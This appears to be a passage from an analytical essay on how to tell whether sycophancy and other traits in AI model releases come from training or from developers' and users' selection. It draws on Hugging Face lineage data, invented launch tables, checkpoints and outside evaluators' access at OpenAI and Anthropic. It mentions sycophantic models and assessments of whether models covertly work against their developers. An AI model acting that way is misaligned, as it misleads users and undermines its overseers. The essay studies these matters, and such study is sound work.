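Without a shared shift, siblings differ more from each other than from their parent, because each has changed separately. They are closer to each other than to their parent only if the shared shift, d, is larger than the typical random change, s. If d is 6 points and s is 3, the typical difference is 6.7 points between parent and child and 4.2 between siblings.

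The changes on Hugging Face had consistent directions. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different license from its parent, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering. The ordering ran broadly from restrictive or commercial licenses, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and to "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to stay open. Fine-tuned models also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift toward English, and their documentation was about half as long.

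Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are responding to pressures in their environment, such as demand for English-language products. Those pressures could include selection, but comparing parents with their children measures transmission change, not selection. Selection for permissive licenses would mean that models with those licenses leave more descendants than models with restrictive ones. Their data set could test this because it includes each model's downloads and children. It might even show that selection favors restrictive licenses, if Llama and Gemma models leave the most descendants while the people who fine-tune them keep replacing their restrictive licenses.

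Shared software is a simpler explanation than selection for the shorter documentation. About 30% of derivative models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues think comes from common fine-tuning software. Developers of unrelated models used similar tools, so their documentation could change in the same way without anyone preferring models with short documentation. Sycophancy could spread similarly if many developers trained on the same human ratings. A trait changing in the same way across independent lineages is therefore weaker evidence of selection than it would be if developers shared no tools or data.

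Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and credit training for a change that selection caused. Developers presumably discard some fine-tuned models before they upload one. If a developer makes ten random variants and publishes the least sycophantic, outsiders see only the parent model and a less sycophantic child.

Licenses and documentation are descriptions that people or software attach to a model, so these results don't show how behavior is inherited. Some trends may also reflect changes to Hugging Face's forms. Siblings may look alike partly because their metadata lists the same parent.

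### Comparing shipped and rejected candidates

The most direct design is to score every candidate on the same test. The selection differential is the shipped version's score minus the candidates' average, and the transmission change is that average minus the previous version's score. The invented numbers below show the percentage of false claims each model agrees with.

| Launch | Previous version | Candidates | Shipped | Transmission change | Selection differential |
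|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 18 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | 18 | 13, 15, 16, 20 | 16 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 9, 11, 13, 15 | 15 | −4 | +3 |
| 4 | 15 | 10, 12, 12, 14 | 14 | −3 | +2 |

Over the four launches, retraining removed 8 points and selection added 8 back, so the released versions end where they began, at 14%. Someone with only the released versions' scores would miss both effects.

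Chance could still explain the result. With four candidates at each of four launches, the developer could have made 256 sets of choices. Fourteen of them give a total selection differential of 8 points or more, so a developer choosing at random would get a total that large about 5.5% of the time. A few more launches with the same pattern would make chance an unlikely explanation.

The calculation requires the trait scores and the launch decisions, but not the models' weights or recipes. It does not show why the developer preferred the sycophantic candidates. Written reasons for each decision would help explain that, as would A/B results for each candidate, which would show whether users preferred the more sycophantic ones and whether the developer followed that preference.

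Comparing finished candidates can fail if a developer makes its real choices early, because the candidates may then be nearly identical. OpenAI merges separately tested adjustments, so selection there may act more on those adjustments than on finished models. Researchers would then need to know how each adjustment affected the trait and whether OpenAI kept it. They could still miss effects that appear only when adjustments are combined, as happened in April 2025.

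Researchers should also avoid reusing the scores that the developer based its choice on. If a gate includes a sycophancy test, the chosen candidate may have scored well partly by luck, which would exaggerate the selection differential. Scoring all the candidates again on new prompts removes this bias.

### Designs that don't need rejected candidates

Some developers sell a consumer chatbot and a model for businesses, both built from the same base model. Researchers can compare the two product lines over several releases if they test both through the same access route. Suppose the rate of agreeing with false claims rises from 14% to 20% in the consumer line and from 14% to 16% in the business line. The consumer line's extra 4-point rise could come from selection by users or from a thumbs-up reward that the developer applied only to the chatbot.

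Finding no difference would be more informative. Both kinds of user influence would then probably be weak, unless the developer had built its model for businesses from its consumer model or another change had offset the effect.

Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also publish checkpoints, which are saved states of a model from different points in training. Researchers can use these checkpoints, which the Allen Institute for AI provides for its OLMo models, to see when in training a trait changed. If a model agrees with 10% of false claims just before reinforcement learning and 18% afterwards, the reward signals are the likely cause. Selection could still have played a part if the developer ran that stage several times and published only the run it liked best.

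Hugging Face's family trees would also allow a test of selection among models. Researchers could score many models fine-tuned from the same parent and check whether the more sycophantic ones have more downloads or descendants. The unpopular models remain available, unlike rejected commercial candidates. However, downloads partly reflect publicity, and a developer choosing a model to build on may want different qualities from someone who wants a chatbot. The trees are also incomplete. Laufer and colleagues did not count Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as relatives, because the developer released each size as a separate base model.

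Researchers can also compare model versions from before and after a training recipe changed on a known date. They need several versions on each side, and preferably only one change at a time. If the trait jumps at that date and is otherwise level, the change in training is the likely cause. If the trait keeps rising while the recipe stays the same, selection is a better explanation, although additional reinforcement learning could also cause the rise.

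A change to the launch gate alone would be especially useful for detecting selection, but developers rarely change one thing at a time. OpenAI's April 2025 update changed several. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information about what had changed.

Habits that users and buyers are unlikely to notice, such as a preferred spelling, can serve as control traits for both chance and changes in training. New pretraining data or distillation from a rival's model should change many of these habits along with sycophancy. If sycophancy rises over several releases while 20 control traits change no more than usual, a broad change in training becomes a less likely explanation.

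Control traits can't rule out a training change that affects only some traits. For example, rewarding user approval during training could raise sycophancy without changing word choice, and so could selection by users. Users may also respond to a word-choice habit without noticing it, in which case that habit isn't a proper control.

### What outside evaluators can see

Developers hold the candidate scores, A/B results and records of launch decisions. Outsiders know about HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o candidate, mainly because employees talked to journalists. In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The arrangements that followed are meant for assessing risk and probably do not provide the data needed to measure selection.

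Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that evaluators previously often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes an exception, in which the company gave testers early checkpoints of GPT-5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes another, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator access to their most capable internal models.

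METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest of the new arrangements. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It is unclear whether this access includes A/B results or rejected candidates.

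In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledging that evaluators would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Such assessments could help explain transmission changes. Gyges doubts that METR can act as a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

Anthropic might object to publishing A/B results because they could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November report on the speed of AI research at the company, says that for this reason Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its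 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named four evaluators. The table draws on OpenAI's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access or task | Use for separating selection from training |
|---|---|---|
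| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and records of training interventions | Could date recipe changes; the unreleased models might include rejected candidates |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Could show how one training run changed a trait |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment evaluations | Could check how well OpenAI measures traits such as deception |
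| Goodfire | Analysis of the internal workings of models during training | Could help explain why a trait changed |

The access listed for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce doesn't include A/B results or models identified as rejected candidates. Checkpoints can't replace these because they show how a model changed during training, not which finished candidate OpenAI preferred. Apollo Research comes closest to having the necessary data, but OpenAI chooses which unreleased models it assesses, and the assessment is about whether models covertly work against their developers.

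Publication rules add another obstacle. The reasons for a launch may exist mainly in employees' recollections, and Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI gave it a rejected candidate that had never left the company, Transluce could report how that candidate compared with the released version only to OpenAI and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report.
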